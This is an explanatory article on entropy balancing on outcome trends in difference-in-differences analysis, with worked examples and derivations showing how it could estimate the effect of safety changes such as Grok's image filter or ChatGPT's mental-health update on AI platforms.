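# Entropy balancing on outcome trends for evaluating safety changes on AI platforms

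## Measuring a safety change without an experiment

Entropy balancing on outcome trends is a statistical method for estimating the effect of a change that nobody tested in a randomised trial. The analyst weights the people the change did not reach so that their average past trend matches that of the people it did reach. The analyst then uses the weighted group to estimate what the affected people would have done without the change. Cefalu, Vegetabile and colleagues (2020), in *Reducing bias in difference-in-differences models using entropy balancing*, developed the method at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, for evaluations of health policy. Operators of AI platforms face the same problem because they often switch on a safety measure for whole groups of users at once.

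When a company tightens the image filter on its platform and harmful requests fall over the next few weeks, it is hard to tell how much of the fall the filter caused. Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X, is an example. About half of some 20,000 images that Grok made between 25 December 2025 and 1 January 2026 showed people in minimal attire, according to *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (2026) by the auditing group AI Forensics, and by 13–14 January the share had dropped below 10%. AI Forensics reasonably took the drop as a sign that X had installed some safeguards. But X had already put image generation behind a paywall on 8 January, as The New York Times (2026) reported, after a craze in which Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in nine days, about fourteen times the number in the previous nine days. xAI announced its filter on revealing edits of real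 people only on 14 January, according to Bloomberg Law's *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People* (2026), though it may have switched the filter on earlier. Paying users may ask for different pictures than free users did, and the craze may have been fading by itself, so the drop alone cannot show how much each of these causes contributed.

Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou (2026), in *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit*, estimated that about 3% of some 50,000 Grok image conversations from February and March 2026 produced sexualised pictures of real people without their consent. They used a different definition and sample, so their figure does not extend the earlier series and should not be read as a further fall from 10% to 3%.

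Companies often make the same kind of before-and-after claim about their own changes. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that a model update cut substandard responses in difficult mental-health conversations by 65% in live traffic. It described no comparison group and warned that, because these conversations are so rare, small differences in measurement can change the numbers substantially. OpenAI also scored the old and new models on more than 1,000 hard conversations, where compliance with its standards rose from 27% to 92%. This is a fair comparison of the two models, but it doesn't measure the effect on ordinary traffic because OpenAI chose the conversations for their difficulty.

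Three kinds of change raise this problem: changes to usage policy, such as the bans on AI-written answers in 18 Stack Exchange communities; filter rollouts, such as xAI's; and restrictions on a model or on access to it, such as Italy's block on ChatGPT in March 2023.

### Potential outcomes and difference-in-differences

Statisticians define an effect by imagining two versions of each user's behaviour. Write $Y_i(1,t)$ for what user $i$ does at time $t$ with the change in force, and $Y_i(0,t)$ for what the same user does at the same time without it. These are the user's potential outcomes. The effect on that user is the difference between them, and nobody can ever observe both. Let $A_i=1$ mark the treated group, the users whom the change reached, and $A_i=0$ the comparison group. The average effect on the treated is then

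$$\text{ATT}=E[\,Y_i(1,\text{after})-Y_i(0,\text{after})\mid A_i=1\,],$$

where $E$ stands for an average. The platform's logs contain the first term. They do not contain the second, because every treated user had the filter.

Difference-in-differences uses the comparison group's change over the same period to estimate how the treated group would have changed without the new safety measure. Suppose a platform turns on a stricter filter in some countries but not others. The outcome is the number of harmful requests per 1,000 image requests.

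| | Month before | Month after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treated accounts | 40 | 25 | −15 |
| Comparison accounts | 30 | 24 | −6 |

The outcome fell by 15 in the treated accounts and by 6 in the comparison accounts, so the estimated effect is −15 − (−6) = −9. The analyst guesses that without the filter the treated accounts' outcome would also have fallen by 6, from 40 to 34, and compares that with the 25 in the logs. A plain before-and-after comparison would have attributed the whole drop of 15 to the filter.

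The guess is only as good as one assumption. Parallel trends holds when, without the change, both groups' averages would have moved by the same amount:

$$E[Y_i(0,\text{after})-Y_i(0,\text{before})\mid A_i=1]=E[Y_i(0,\text{after})-Y_i(0,\text{before})\mid A_i=0].$$

When this equation does not hold, the difference-in-differences estimate equals the average effect on the treated plus the left side minus the right. The added term is the difference in how the groups' outcomes would have changed without the safety change, and nothing in the output shows that the estimate includes it.

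The assumption is weaker than it may look, because it allows the groups to start at different levels. A ten-point gap between the treated accounts and the others cancels out, provided the gap would have stayed at ten points without the safety change. But the assumption also depends on the scale of measurement. Roth, Sant'Anna and colleagues (2023), in *What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences*, a survey of the econometrics, point out that trends which are parallel in levels will generally not be parallel in logarithms. The comparison accounts in the example fell by 6 points, which is also 20%. If the treated accounts would have fallen by 20% too, they would have reached 32, and the effect is −7. The analyst has to choose between points and percentages, because the choice can't be determined from the four averages.

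Users must also not react before the change takes effect. If they hear that a filter is coming and rush to make images while they still can, the "before" average is too high and the filter looks more effective than it was. Finally, the change must not affect what the comparison accounts do. If it does, the problem is called interference.

No data can prove parallel trends, because the left side of the equation contains $Y_i(0,\text{after})$ for accounts that had the filter, and we can't observe what their outcomes would have been without it. More users or longer histories make the other three averages more precise, but this one remains unobserved. Roth and colleagues cite an example from the economists Kahn-Lang and Lang, in which boys and girls grow in parallel until about age 13 and then diverge. Someone who assumed the parallel growth would have continued could wrongly conclude that bar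 mitzvahs make boys taller.

### What past trends can and cannot reveal

Analysts usually check earlier months instead. Suppose that two months before the filter, the treated accounts stood at 48 and the comparison accounts at 32. The treated accounts were already falling by 8 points a month, while the others fell by 2. If whatever caused the extra 6-point fall continued, the treated accounts would have dropped by 12 points to 28 after the filter's start date even without the filter, and the true effect is −3, a third of the original estimate.

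Diverging pre-trends like these suggest that the comparison group is a poor stand-in, but they don't prove it, since the cause of the divergence might have stopped in the same month. Such divergence is common when the treated group already differs from everyone else. *When your difference-in-differences has too many differences*, a post on the World Bank's Development Impact blog, gives the example of firms that start exporting, which were probably already on a different productivity path from the average firm. Safety changes seem especially prone to this divergence because operators tend to act where abuse is climbing, as X did with Grok, which selects a treated group for its unusual recent history.

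The usual check of the parallel-trends assumption computes a difference-in-differences between two dates *before* the change, when the true effect must be zero, and tests whether the result differs significantly from zero. If it does not, the analyst proceeds with the evaluation. For example, *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes* (2025) fitted trend lines to the period before an AI writing tool arrived, found no significant difference in slope between countries that later got the tool and countries that did not, and treated the assumption as satisfied. This practice has three known weaknesses.

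The most basic problem is low power, meaning that the test often misses a real gap. Roth and colleagues illustrate why this matters with a change that has no effect and two groups that drift apart at a steady rate. The drift produces the same gap before the change as after it. So if the estimates are equally noisy, a drift that the test would detect half the time will also produce a "significant" effect half the time, which is ten times the 5% error rate the analyst assumes. In the simulations of *Beyond the Illusion of Power* (2026), with a sample of 1,000, the test detected a drift of 0.05 standard deviations per period in 63% of runs. In the other 37%, the analyst would have gone ahead with the analysis. After four periods, this drift reaches 0.2 standard deviations, which is as large as the treatment effect in another part of the same simulations.

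Proceeding only when the test is passed can also distort the estimate, a problem that Roth (2022) examined in theory and in simulations in *Pretest with Caution*. The invented numbers show how this happens. Suppose chance raises the treated group's measured average in the month before the filter from 40 to 44. Its past fall now looks like 4 points against the comparison group's 2, a difference that could easily pass the test in noisy data. But 44 is also the starting point for the later comparison, so the estimate becomes (25 − 44) − (24 − 30) = −13. The chance error that hid the drift has also moved the estimate further from −3 than the original −9 was. This does not happen in every case, and the selection is harmless when past and future trends truly are parallel. *Valid Inference when Testing Violations of Parallel Trends for Difference-in-Differences* (Mikhaeil and Harshaw, 2025) credits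 de Chaisemartin and D'Haultfœuille with showing that the usual confidence intervals then remain valid, though sometimes wider than necessary.

A failed test also leaves the analyst with no guidance. Roth and colleagues expect that with enough precision researchers will nearly always reject exactly parallel past trends, and data from millions of accounts allow that much precision. The test is therefore likely to be too lenient in a study of 18 communities, while in a study of 18 million users it will flag gaps far too small to matter.

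Recent work tries to repair this by measuring how large the past gap is. Mikhaeil and Harshaw have the analyst set an acceptable gap in advance. If the past gap is smaller, the analyst reports an interval widened to allow for a similar gap afterwards, and otherwise reports nothing. They tried this on a Vietnamese reform that abolished some district councils. For cultural programmes and tap water, the past gaps were acceptable and the widened intervals included zero. For agricultural centres, the gap was too large, so they gave no estimate. When the history is long, de Chaisemartin (2026), in *Using Pre-Trends for Inference in Difference-in-Differences*, instead proposes ranking the gap after the change against all the gaps before it, and counting it as evidence of an effect only if it stands out. This might suit daily platform logs well, as long as the usual size of the gaps stays stable.

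*Heterogeneous Treatment Effects via Dynamic Panel Data Methods* (2024) proves that when an outcome depends on its own earlier values, parallel trends can fail later even if two groups' past trends match exactly and there is no sampling noise. No test of past trends could detect this failure, because the past trends don't differ.

### Four responses to diverging trends

An analyst who finds that the groups were moving differently can abandon the design. Cefalu and colleagues report that the health-policy researchers Daw and Hatfield recommend this. A second option is to extrapolate the gap, as in the step from −9 to −3 above, though Development Impact calls exact continuation "a very strong assumption", particularly with few earlier periods. A third, from *A More Credible Approach to Parallel Trends* (Rambachan and Roth, 2023), is to bound the bias by limiting how far the later gap may differ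 from the earlier ones and reporting the range of effects consistent with that limit. A fourth is to reweight the comparison group so that its past trend matches the treated group's.

Reweighting is the only one of these that changes the makeup of the comparison group. Comparison accounts with an average fall of 2 points a month may include some that were falling by 8 or 10. Giving those accounts more weight, and the flat or rising ones less, can bring the weighted average fall to 8. Entropy balancing chooses such weights while keeping them as nearly equal as possible. Cefalu and colleagues show that the resulting estimate is right under two assumptions. Overlap requires that the comparison group contain accounts with past trends like those of the treated accounts. Persistence requires that groups whose trends match before the change would have continued to match afterward without the change.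 Analysts can use the logs to check whether overlap is plausible, but persistence concerns the same unobservable quantity as parallel trends. Reweighting therefore still relies on an untestable assumption, though it may be easier to defend.

### No published application to an AI platform

As of December 2026 there appears to be no published study that applies entropy balancing on outcome trends to a safety change on an AI platform, though several studies use related methods. *The Double-edged Effect of Banning Generative AI on Online Question-and-Answer Communities* (2026) combines difference-in-differences with matching to study the Stack Exchange bans, but it matches communities on their characteristics in the five weeks before the first ban and does not balance trends. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023) studies Italy's block with plain difference-in-differences,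 and *Beyond Code* (2025) applies difference-in-differences with matched users from France and Portugal to the same block. *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024) uses a form of synthetic control, which builds a weighted mix of untreated units to reproduce a treated unit's past. *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (2026) also uses a form of synthetic control, and found that posting in one forum's section for AI-generated material rose after the US TAKE IT DOWN Act passed.

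The closest recent statistical work is *Looking Forward to Constructing Better Causal Comparisons* (2026), which applies entropy balancing to *predicted* changes in people's earnings. The paper checks its estimates against experimental results, and of the estimates compared, entropy balancing came closest to the experimental difference-in-differences figure. This is encouraging for the general idea, but earnings are very different from requests to an image generator, and predicted changes are not the same as past trends.

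The method therefore has no track record on AI platforms. Recent platform restrictions can still show whether its assumptions could have held there: whether some users were not restricted, whether outcomes for some of those users had followed similar trends to outcomes for restricted users, and whether there was reason to expect those trends to stay similar without the restriction.

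## How entropy balancing on outcome trends works

Survey statisticians have long reweighted their samples to match the census. If too few young people answer a poll, the pollster gives each young respondent more weight, so that the weighted sample has the right share of young people. Hainmueller (2012), in *Entropy Balancing for Causal Effects*, applied the same idea to treated and untreated groups. Researchers had usually tried to make such groups comparable by estimating each person's probability of treatment and weighting or matching people by it. They then checked whether the groups' characteristics agreed, and if not, they changed the model and tried again. In entropy balancing, the analyst first lists the averages that must agree, and an algorithm then finds weights that make them agree exactly while staying as close to equal as possible.

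Other researchers combined these weights with difference-in-differences but balanced the levels of background characteristics. Cefalu and colleagues instead included each person's pre-trend among the variables whose averages must match between the groups.

### The four assumptions

Let $t_e$ be the time when the change takes effect. Let $\delta_i(0,t)$ be the slope of $Y_i(0,t)$, the rate at which user $i$'s outcome would be moving at time $t$ without the change. Let $\delta_i(t)$ be the slope of the outcome in the logs. Each comparison user has a weight $w$, and these weights average to one, so $E[w\,\delta\mid A=0]$ is the comparison group's weighted average slope.

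Weighted difference-in-differences needs a weighted form of parallel trends. There must be weights for which the comparison group's average slope, from the change onward, equals the slope the treated group would have had without the change:

$$E[\delta(0,t)\mid A=1]=E[w\,\delta(0,t)\mid A=0]\quad\text{for all } t\ge t_e.$$

Nobody can check this equation, any more than ordinary parallel trends, and it gives no hint about which weights to use. Cefalu and colleagues therefore derive it from two other statements. One is that some weights make the observed pre-trends match:

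$$E[\delta(t)\mid A=1]=E[w\,\delta(t)\mid A=0]\quad\text{for all } t<t_e.$$

Both sides of this equation are in the logs. The other statement is persistence, which links the past to the future. For any weights $w$,

$$\text{if } E[\delta(0,t)\mid A=1]=E[w\,\delta(0,t)\mid A=0]\ \text{ for all } t<t_e,\ \text{ then the same equation holds for all } t\ge t_e.$$

The remaining assumption is overlap. For every treated user $i$,

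$$\Pr(A=1\mid\delta_i(t))<1,$$

which means that no treated user has a pre-trend found only among treated users. As in ordinary difference-in-differences, there must also be no early reactions and no interference.

### Why matched pre-trends and persistence are enough

Nobody has the filter before $t_e$, so every outcome logged before then is an untreated outcome. Matching the observed pre-trends therefore matches the untreated pre-trends. Persistence extends that match past $t_e$, which proves that weighted parallel trends hold.

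A slope added up over time is a change. If the average slopes agree at every moment after $t_e$, the average changes must agree too:

$$\begin{aligned}E[w(Y(0,t)-Y(0,t_e))\mid A=0]&=\int_{t_e}^{t}E[w\,\delta(0,s)\mid A=0]\,ds\\&=\int_{t_e}^{t}E[\delta(0,s)\mid A=1]\,ds\\&=E[Y(0,t)-Y(0,t_e)\mid A=1].\end{aligned}$$

So the weighted comparison group changes by exactly as much as the treated group would have changed without the filter. The last step puts this into the weighted difference-in-differences formula:

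$$\begin{aligned}\text{DID}(t)&=E[Y(t)-Y(t_e)\mid A=1]-E[w(Y(t)-Y(t_e))\mid A=0]\\&=E[Y(1,t)-Y(1,t_e)\mid A=1]-E[Y(0,t)-Y(0,t_e)\mid A=1]\\&=E[Y(1,t)-Y(0,t)\mid A=1].\end{aligned}$$

The final line is the average effect on the treated at time $t$. The two starting values cancel because $Y(1,t_e)=Y(0,t_e)$, meaning the change has not yet affected anyone when the analyst takes the starting measurement. On a platform, a filter can cut requests within minutes, so the starting value has to come from the last period before the switch, not from the day of the switch. With daily or monthly data, differences between periods replace the slopes, and the proof is otherwise the same.

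The proof doesn't require the two groups to have the same outcome level, and Cefalu and colleagues found no justification for balancing levels. The algebra doesn't use overlap either, but without overlap there may be no weights that match the pre-trends.

Most of the proof is routine, and nearly all of its substance is in the persistence assumption. The assumptions are sufficient but not necessary, because an estimate can be right without them if the errors happen to cancel.

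### Finding the weights

In real data the analyst has an estimated pre-trend $\hat d_i$ for each of $N_0$ comparison accounts and the treated accounts' average pre-trend $\bar d_1$. Let $q_i$ be a starting weight, normally $1/N_0$ for everyone. It is convenient to have the weights sum to one instead of averaging one, which changes only their scale. Entropy balancing then solves

$$\min_{w}\ \sum_{i:A_i=0}w_i\log\frac{w_i}{q_i}\qquad\text{subject to}\qquad\sum_{i:A_i=0}w_i\hat d_i=\bar d_1,\qquad\sum_{i:A_i=0}w_i=1,\qquad w_i>0.$$

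The sum on the left is the relative entropy of the new weights with respect to the starting ones. It is zero when the weights equal their starting values and grows as they move away from them. The analyst can add more conditions, such as requiring the average account age or the average squared slope to match.

The solution comes from the standard method for minimising under constraints. Attach a multiplier $\lambda$ to the condition on slopes and a multiplier $\mu$ to the condition that the weights sum to one:

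$$L=\sum_i w_i\log\frac{w_i}{q_i}-\lambda\Big(\sum_i w_i\hat d_i-\bar d_1\Big)-\mu\Big(\sum_i w_i-1\Big).$$

Setting the derivative with respect to each $w_i$ to zero gives

$$\log\frac{w_i}{q_i}+1-\lambda\hat d_i-\mu=0,\qquad\text{so}\qquad w_i=q_i\,e^{\lambda\hat d_i}\,e^{\mu-1}.$$

The factor $e^{\mu-1}$ is the same for every account. Choosing it so that the weights sum to one leaves

$$w_i=\frac{q_i\,e^{\lambda\hat d_i}}{\sum_j q_j\,e^{\lambda\hat d_j}}.$$

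Each weight is proportional to $q_i e^{\lambda\hat d_i}$. Exponentials are always positive, so the solution meets the condition $w_i>0$ automatically.

Only $\lambda$ is left to find. At $\lambda=0$ the weights equal the starting weights. Raising $\lambda$ moves weight towards accounts with higher slopes, so the weighted average slope rises. The derivative of this average with respect to $\lambda$ is the weighted variance of the slopes, which is positive unless all the slopes are equal. As $\lambda$ goes from minus infinity to plus infinity, the average moves from the lowest slope in the comparison group to the highest. There is therefore exactly one solution if the target lies strictly between those two slopes, and none if it lies outside them.

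With several conditions, each has its own multiplier and the exponent becomes a sum. Hainmueller solves for the multipliers with a variant of Newton's method, usually within seconds even in moderately large datasets. Zhao and Percival (2015) show in *Entropy balancing is doubly robust* that a solution exists only if the treated group's averages lie inside the region enclosed by the comparison units' values.

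### An example with three groups of accounts

Suppose a platform applies a filter to some accounts and compares them with accounts that didn't get it. Before the filter, the treated accounts' flagged requests were rising by 3 a month on average. The comparison accounts fall into three equally large groups, whose flagged requests were rising by 0, 2 and 4 a month, for an unweighted average of 2.

Write $x=e^{2\lambda}$. The three groups' weights are then in the ratio $1:x:x^2$, and their average slope must be 3:

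$$\frac{0+2x+4x^2}{1+x+x^2}=3,\qquad\text{so}\qquad x^2-x-3=0\qquad\text{and}\qquad x=\frac{1+\sqrt{13}}{2}\approx 2.303.$$

Dividing $1$, $2.303$ and $5.303$ by their sum gives weights of about 0.116, 0.268 and 0.616. The multiplier $\lambda$ is about 0.417, so each additional request per month of past growth multiplies an account's weight by about 1.5.

Suppose the treated accounts' flagged requests fall by 1 after the filter arrives, while the comparison groups keep rising by 0, 2 and 4. The unweighted average change in the comparison groups is 2, so the unweighted estimate is −1 − 2 = −3. The weighted average change is 0.116 × 0 + 0.268 × 2 + 0.616 × 4 = 3, so the weighted estimate is −1 − 3 = −4. The unweighted estimate understates the filter's effect because it compares the treated accounts with accounts that were growing more slowly.

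The correction costs some precision. If the comparison accounts' outcomes vary independently with variance $\sigma^2$, their weighted average has variance $\sigma^2\sum_i w_i^2$. An equally weighted average of $n$ accounts would have variance $\sigma^2/n$. Setting the two equal gives the effective sample size:

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{1}{\sum_i w_i^2}.$$

With 1,000 accounts in each group, the weights above give an effective sample size of about 2,150 out of 3,000, or 72%. This moderate loss raises the standard error of the comparison average by about 18%. The loss can be much smaller, as in the Medicare data that Cefalu and colleagues analysed, where weighting reduced 36,588 comparison patients to an effective 35,072 for one outcome and 34,737 for another. The formula overstates the effective sample size when the outcomes of accounts in the same country or community move together, because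 those accounts provide less independent information than the same number of unrelated accounts.

The loss grows quickly as the treated group's pre-trend moves towards the edge of the comparison group's range.

| Treated mean slope | Weight on slope 0 | Weight on slope 2 | Weight on slope 4 | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 100% |
| 3 | 0.116 | 0.268 | 0.616 | 72% |
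| 3.9 | 0.002 | 0.046 | 0.952 | 37% |
| 4.5 | none | none | none | none |

At 3.9, the estimate depends almost entirely on the fastest-growing group. If an outage limited that group's next rise to 2 instead of 4, the predicted change for the treated accounts would drop by 1.9, and nearly all of that drop would be included in the estimated effect of the filter. Hainmueller suggests trimming very large weights and checking whether the results are sensitive to them.

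No positive weights can match a target slope of 4.5, because a weighted average of 0, 2 and 4 cannot exceed 4. The analyst can drop the treated accounts that were growing faster than any comparison account and estimate the effect on the rest. This may be the best available option, but the estimate then doesn't cover the accounts with the steepest growth, which probably worried the operator most.

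Some other balancing methods would give an answer for a target of 4.5. Jin and Zubizarreta (2025), in *Cross-Balancing for Data-Informed Design and Efficient Analysis of Observational Studies*, minimise the sum of squared weights and allow negative weights unless the analyst rules them out. With exact balance and a target of 3, this approach gives weights of 0.083, 0.333 and 0.583 and an effective sample size of 73%, so the choice between the two methods hardly matters here. With a target of 4.5, it gives −0.29, 0.33 and 0.96, which extrapolates beyond every slope in the data by subtracting the flat accounts. Entropy balancing has no solution at that target, so the analyst at least knows that something is wrong.

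The algorithm can find a solution even when overlap fails. Suppose half the treated accounts had a slope of 0 and half had a slope of 6. Their average is 3, so the algorithm would return the same weights as before, with perfect balance and an effective sample size of 72%, even though no comparison account was growing by close to 6 a month. To check overlap, the analyst has to compare the whole distribution of slopes in both groups.

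### Estimating each account's trend

In the example, the slopes were known, but in practice the analyst has to estimate them from a limited number of readings per account. Cefalu and colleagues consider two ways of doing so. One is to use first differences, which are the slopes between neighbouring readings. If account $i$'s monthly readings are $Y_{i1},Y_{i2},Y_{i3},\ldots$, the first differences are $Y_{i2}-Y_{i1}$, $Y_{i3}-Y_{i2}$ and so on, and the analyst balances the average of each one separately. The other is to fit a line $Y_i(t)=\beta_{i0}+\beta_{i1}t+\varepsilon_{it}$ to each account's readings and balance the average of the fitted slopes $\hat\beta_{i1}$. Fitting a quadratic curve instead would add a second coefficient to balance.

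Three invented accounts, each with four monthly readings, show how the two can disagree:

| Account | Readings | Fitted slope | First differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady climb | 10, 13, 16, 19 | 3 | 3, 3, 3 |
| Early jump | 10, 20, 20, 20 | 3 | 10, 0, 0 |
| Late jump | 10, 10, 10, 20 | 3 | 0, 0, 10 |

The fitted slope is 3 for all three accounts, but we shouldn't expect the same value from each in the fifth month. The account that jumped early seems to have settled at 20, while the one that jumped late may be starting a period of rapid growth. If most treated accounts had jumped late, a comparison group of steady climbers would match their fitted slope exactly but could still predict their later months poorly. A fitted line has this problem whenever the true paths bend differently in the two groups.

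First differences distinguish the three accounts, but they are noisier than a fitted slope. If each reading has an independent error with variance $\sigma^2$, a monthly difference has an error variance of $2\sigma^2$, ten times that of the slope of a line fitted to four readings. If the late jump came from one bad weekend, balancing on first differences would give more weight to comparison accounts that also jumped by chance, and those accounts would tend to fall back the next month.

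The fitted slope is a weighted sum of the first differences, with weights 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3 for four evenly spaced readings, so balancing every first difference also balances the average fitted slope. Balancing on first differences is stricter because it imposes three conditions instead of one, and it usually leaves a smaller effective sample size. First differences seem better suited to countries or large communities, where each reading averages over many people. For single accounts, many of which have no flagged requests in most months, a fitted line is probably safer.

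The analyst should choose which variables to balance before looking at any outcomes from after the change. Using the same outcomes to choose the variables and estimate the effect introduces what Jin and Zubizarreta call "double-dipping" bias. If later outcomes must guide the choice, Jin and Zubizarreta recommend splitting the data at random, choosing the variables in one half and computing the weights in the other, then swapping the halves.

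### What persistence requires

Despite its name, persistence allows trends to change in any way, as long as they would have changed in the same way in both groups.

One set of conditions that guarantees this has two parts. Let $\Delta_i$ be the amount by which unit $i$'s outcome would have changed after $t_e$ without the intervention. Suppose that units with the same measured past slope $d$ would have changed alike on average in both groups, and that this average change is a linear function of the slope:

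$$E[\Delta\mid d,\,A=1]=E[\Delta\mid d,\,A=0]=a+b\,d.$$

The weighted comparison group then changes on average by

$$\sum_i w_i(a+b\,\hat d_i)=a+b\,\bar d_1,$$

which is what the treated group would have done. The analyst never needs to know $a$ or $b$.

This is the main advantage over extrapolating a past gap. Suppose a craze had been driving up flagged requests but was fading everywhere when the filter arrived, so that without the filter accounts would have changed by $1-0.5d$. The three comparison groups then change by 1, 0 and −1, and their weighted average is −0.5. If the treated accounts fell by 1, the filter's true effect is −0.5, which is also the weighted estimate. The unweighted estimate is −1. An analyst who assumed that the treated accounts would keep outgrowing the others by 1 a month would estimate −2, four times the true effect.

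The same decomposition of errors applies to any weighted comparison group. *Looking Forward to Constructing Better Causal Comparisons* (2026) forecasts each unit's untreated change and shows that the error of a difference-in-differences estimate is exactly the gap in forecast changes between the treated and weighted comparison groups plus the gap in their average forecast errors. When the forecast is a linear function of the past slope, balancing the slopes removes the gap in forecasts but not the gap in forecast errors. A surprise that affects everyone equally, such as a platform-wide outage, shifts both groups' average forecast errors by the same amount and cancels out, while one that affects only the treated accounts remains in the estimate's error.

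The assumption that units with the same past slope would have changed alike is harder to defend for safety measures. Flagged requests might rise by 3 a month both for a long-time user who joined a craze and for a newcomer exploring the image generator. The craze may end next week, while the newcomer may keep experimenting for months. If the operator aimed its restriction at the craze, the treated group would contain mostly long-time users following it, and the weighted comparison group mostly newcomers. Even with perfectly matched slopes, the estimate would then wrongly attribute the drop in requests from the end of the craze to the restriction.

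Adding constraints to the optimisation can help with this. Balancing account age along with the slopes would adjust for the newcomers, but it would somewhat reduce the effective sample size. The analyst can only balance what the logs record, though, and operators often act on information missing from the logs, such as press inquiries or a warning from a regulator. Noise in the slopes can also violate the condition, because two accounts with the same measured slope may have had different true slopes.

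### Why linearity matters

The words "for any weights" in the definition of persistence make it a very strong assumption. In the example with three groups of accounts, many sets of weights give an average slope of 3. If the fastest-growing group has weight $c$, the flat group must have weight $c-0.5$ and the middle group $1.5-2c$, so any $c$ between 0.5 and 0.75 gives positive weights. When the groups go on to change by 0, 2 and 4, the predicted change for the treated accounts is 3 for every choice of $c$. But if the fastest-growing group slows slightly and changes by 3 instead of 4, the prediction becomes $3-c$, which can be anything from 2.25 to 2.5. The entropy weights give 2.38. Persistence can't hold for every such set of weights, because the treated accounts can't have changed by several different amounts.

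Liu (2025), in *Synthetic Parallel Trends*, proves a general version of this for groups such as states or countries. If negative weights are allowed, the sets of weights that reproduce the treated group's pre-trends either all give the same prediction or together can give any number. The predictions are the same only if the later changes are a linear function of the earlier ones plus a constant. Requiring weights of zero or more keeps the prediction between the smallest and largest change in the comparison groups. Liu proposes reporting the whole range of predictions instead of picking one.

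Entropy balancing requires persistence to hold only for the weights that the algorithm returns. But the algorithm chooses those weights because they are close to equal, and without linearity there is no general reason to expect the most nearly equal weights to track the treated group.

Zhao and Percival show that entropy balancing also works, in large samples, when the logarithm of the odds of being treated is a linear function of the balanced variables, provided that there is overlap and that treatment is otherwise unrelated to what would have happened without it. In the example, every extra request a month of past growth would multiply an account's odds of getting the filter by the same factor. The weights $e^{\lambda d}$ have the same form as those odds, so they reproduce the treated group's entire distribution of slopes, not only its average. Statisticians call the method doubly robust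 because it works if either the outcome or the log odds of treatment is linear in the balanced variables. It is hard to say how often a platform's decisions would come close to meeting the conditions on treatment. A rule that restricts every account above a fixed rate of growth would not, because it leaves no untreated accounts above that rate.

When neither relation is linear, matching the average slope is not enough. Suppose 20% of the treated accounts had a slope of 0, 10% had a slope of 2 and 70% had a slope of 4. Their average is 3, so the weights are again 0.116, 0.268 and 0.616. This time the fastest-growing accounts in both groups have reached a daily limit on requests, so they would stop growing even without the filter. Accounts with past slopes of 0, 2 and 4 would then change by 0, 2 and 0. The treated accounts would have risen by 0.1 × 2 = 0.2, but the weighted comparison group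 rises by 0.268 × 2 = 0.54 because it gives too much weight to accounts with a slope of 2. If the treated accounts actually fell by 1, the true effect is −1.2 and the estimate is −1.54, which is 28% too large. Without the filter, accounts with the same past slope would have changed by the same amount in both groups, so the whole error comes from the nonlinear relation between past slope and later change.

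Balancing the average squared slope as well would give the correct estimate of −1.2 in this example. The treated accounts' average squared slope is 11.6, against 10.9 in the weighted comparison group. The only weights that match both averages are 0.2, 0.1 and 0.7, and they reduce the effective sample size from 72% to 62%. Cefalu and colleagues describe balancing both averages as common practice. The example has only three distinct slopes, so matching both averages matches the whole distribution. Real accounts have many different slopes, so balancing squares corrects only for relations that are roughly quadratic.

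Balancing more dates does not remove the problem. Xu (2021), in *Causal Inference with Panel Data*, simulated 200 countries over 24 years. Some had volatile economies that fluctuated around a constant level, others grew steadily, and the treatment went only to a quarter of the steady growers. Weights that balanced the average at each of the first eight dates could reproduce the treated countries' gradual growth partly by combining volatile countries whose swings offset one another. After those dates, the treated countries would have kept growing while the volatile ones stayed around the same level. Something similar could happen on a platform if sporadic bursts of abuse from many accounts produced the same monthly averages as steady growth in others.

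The curve can also involve several variables at once. *Kernel Balancing* (Hazlett, 2016) simulated peacekeeping missions that had no effect on how long peace lasted after a civil war. Both the missions and the length of peace depended on the war's intensity, measured as deaths divided by duration. Entropy balancing matched the averages of deaths and duration almost perfectly, but it only modestly improved the match on their ratio, and it wrongly estimated a large effect.

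Hazlett's alternative, kernel balancing, replaces each unit's data with a list of how similar that unit is to every other unit, and then balances the averages of those similarity scores. This makes the groups match on the averages of a wide range of smooth functions of the data, so the analyst doesn't have to guess which ones matter. In the simulation it was approximately unbiased. In *Trajectory Balancing*, Hazlett and Xu (2018) apply the idea to outcome histories, so that the weighted comparison units resemble the treated ones in the shape of their past as well as in its average at each date. There are usually too many conditions to meet exactly, so the method balances them approximately, starting with the broadest patterns in the histories and stopping where an upper bound on the bias is smallest.

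## Tests on simulated data and on a Medicare insurance trial

Cefalu and colleagues simulated 1,000 comparison units and 500 treated units, each with four readings before the intervention and one after it. They set the true effect to zero, so any average estimate other than zero was bias. Each unit's readings followed its own path over time, plus random errors with a variance of 1. They varied the errors' autocorrelation (how closely each error resembles the previous one) from 0 to 0.99. At 0 the errors are independent, while at 0.99 a unit that reads too high in one period will read too high by nearly the same amount in the next.

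The researchers compared an unadjusted difference-in-differences estimate with one adjusted by matching and one adjusted by entropy balancing. For matching, they paired each treated unit with a comparison unit that had a similar fitted slope, used each comparison unit at most once, and excluded pairs whose slopes differed by more than 0.2 standard deviations. For entropy balancing, they weighted the comparison units so that their average fitted slope equaled the treated group's.

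They also computed each estimate with two versions of the regression. One gave each period its own effect, shared by both groups, which absorbs any event that affects everyone at once. The other replaced these period effects with a single straight line through time.

### Straight paths, with and without overlap

In the most favourable scenario, every unit's underlying path was a straight line. The comparison units' slopes averaged 0 with a standard deviation of 0.2, and the treated units' slopes averaged −0.2 with a standard deviation of 0.1, so treated units had plenty of comparison units with similar slopes. With period effects, the unadjusted estimate compares the fifth reading with the average of the first four. The fifth period comes 2.5 periods after the midpoint of the first four, and in that time the treated group falls by 0.2 × 2.5 = 0.5 relative to the comparison group. The unadjusted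 estimate would therefore be about −0.5 for an intervention with no effect.

Matching and entropy balancing both reduced the bias, and both did better as the autocorrelation rose. Entropy balancing with the straight-line regression removed most of the bias at every level of autocorrelation, while matching with the same regression did not. This may be because matched pairs only have to be close, whereas entropy balancing makes the average slopes exactly equal.

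Cefalu and colleagues also simulated two groups with the same average trends. All the estimates were approximately unbiased, so weighting introduced little or no bias when the trends already matched. But they did not simulate treated units being chosen because of a chance spike in their readings, and a platform operator might well choose units that way.

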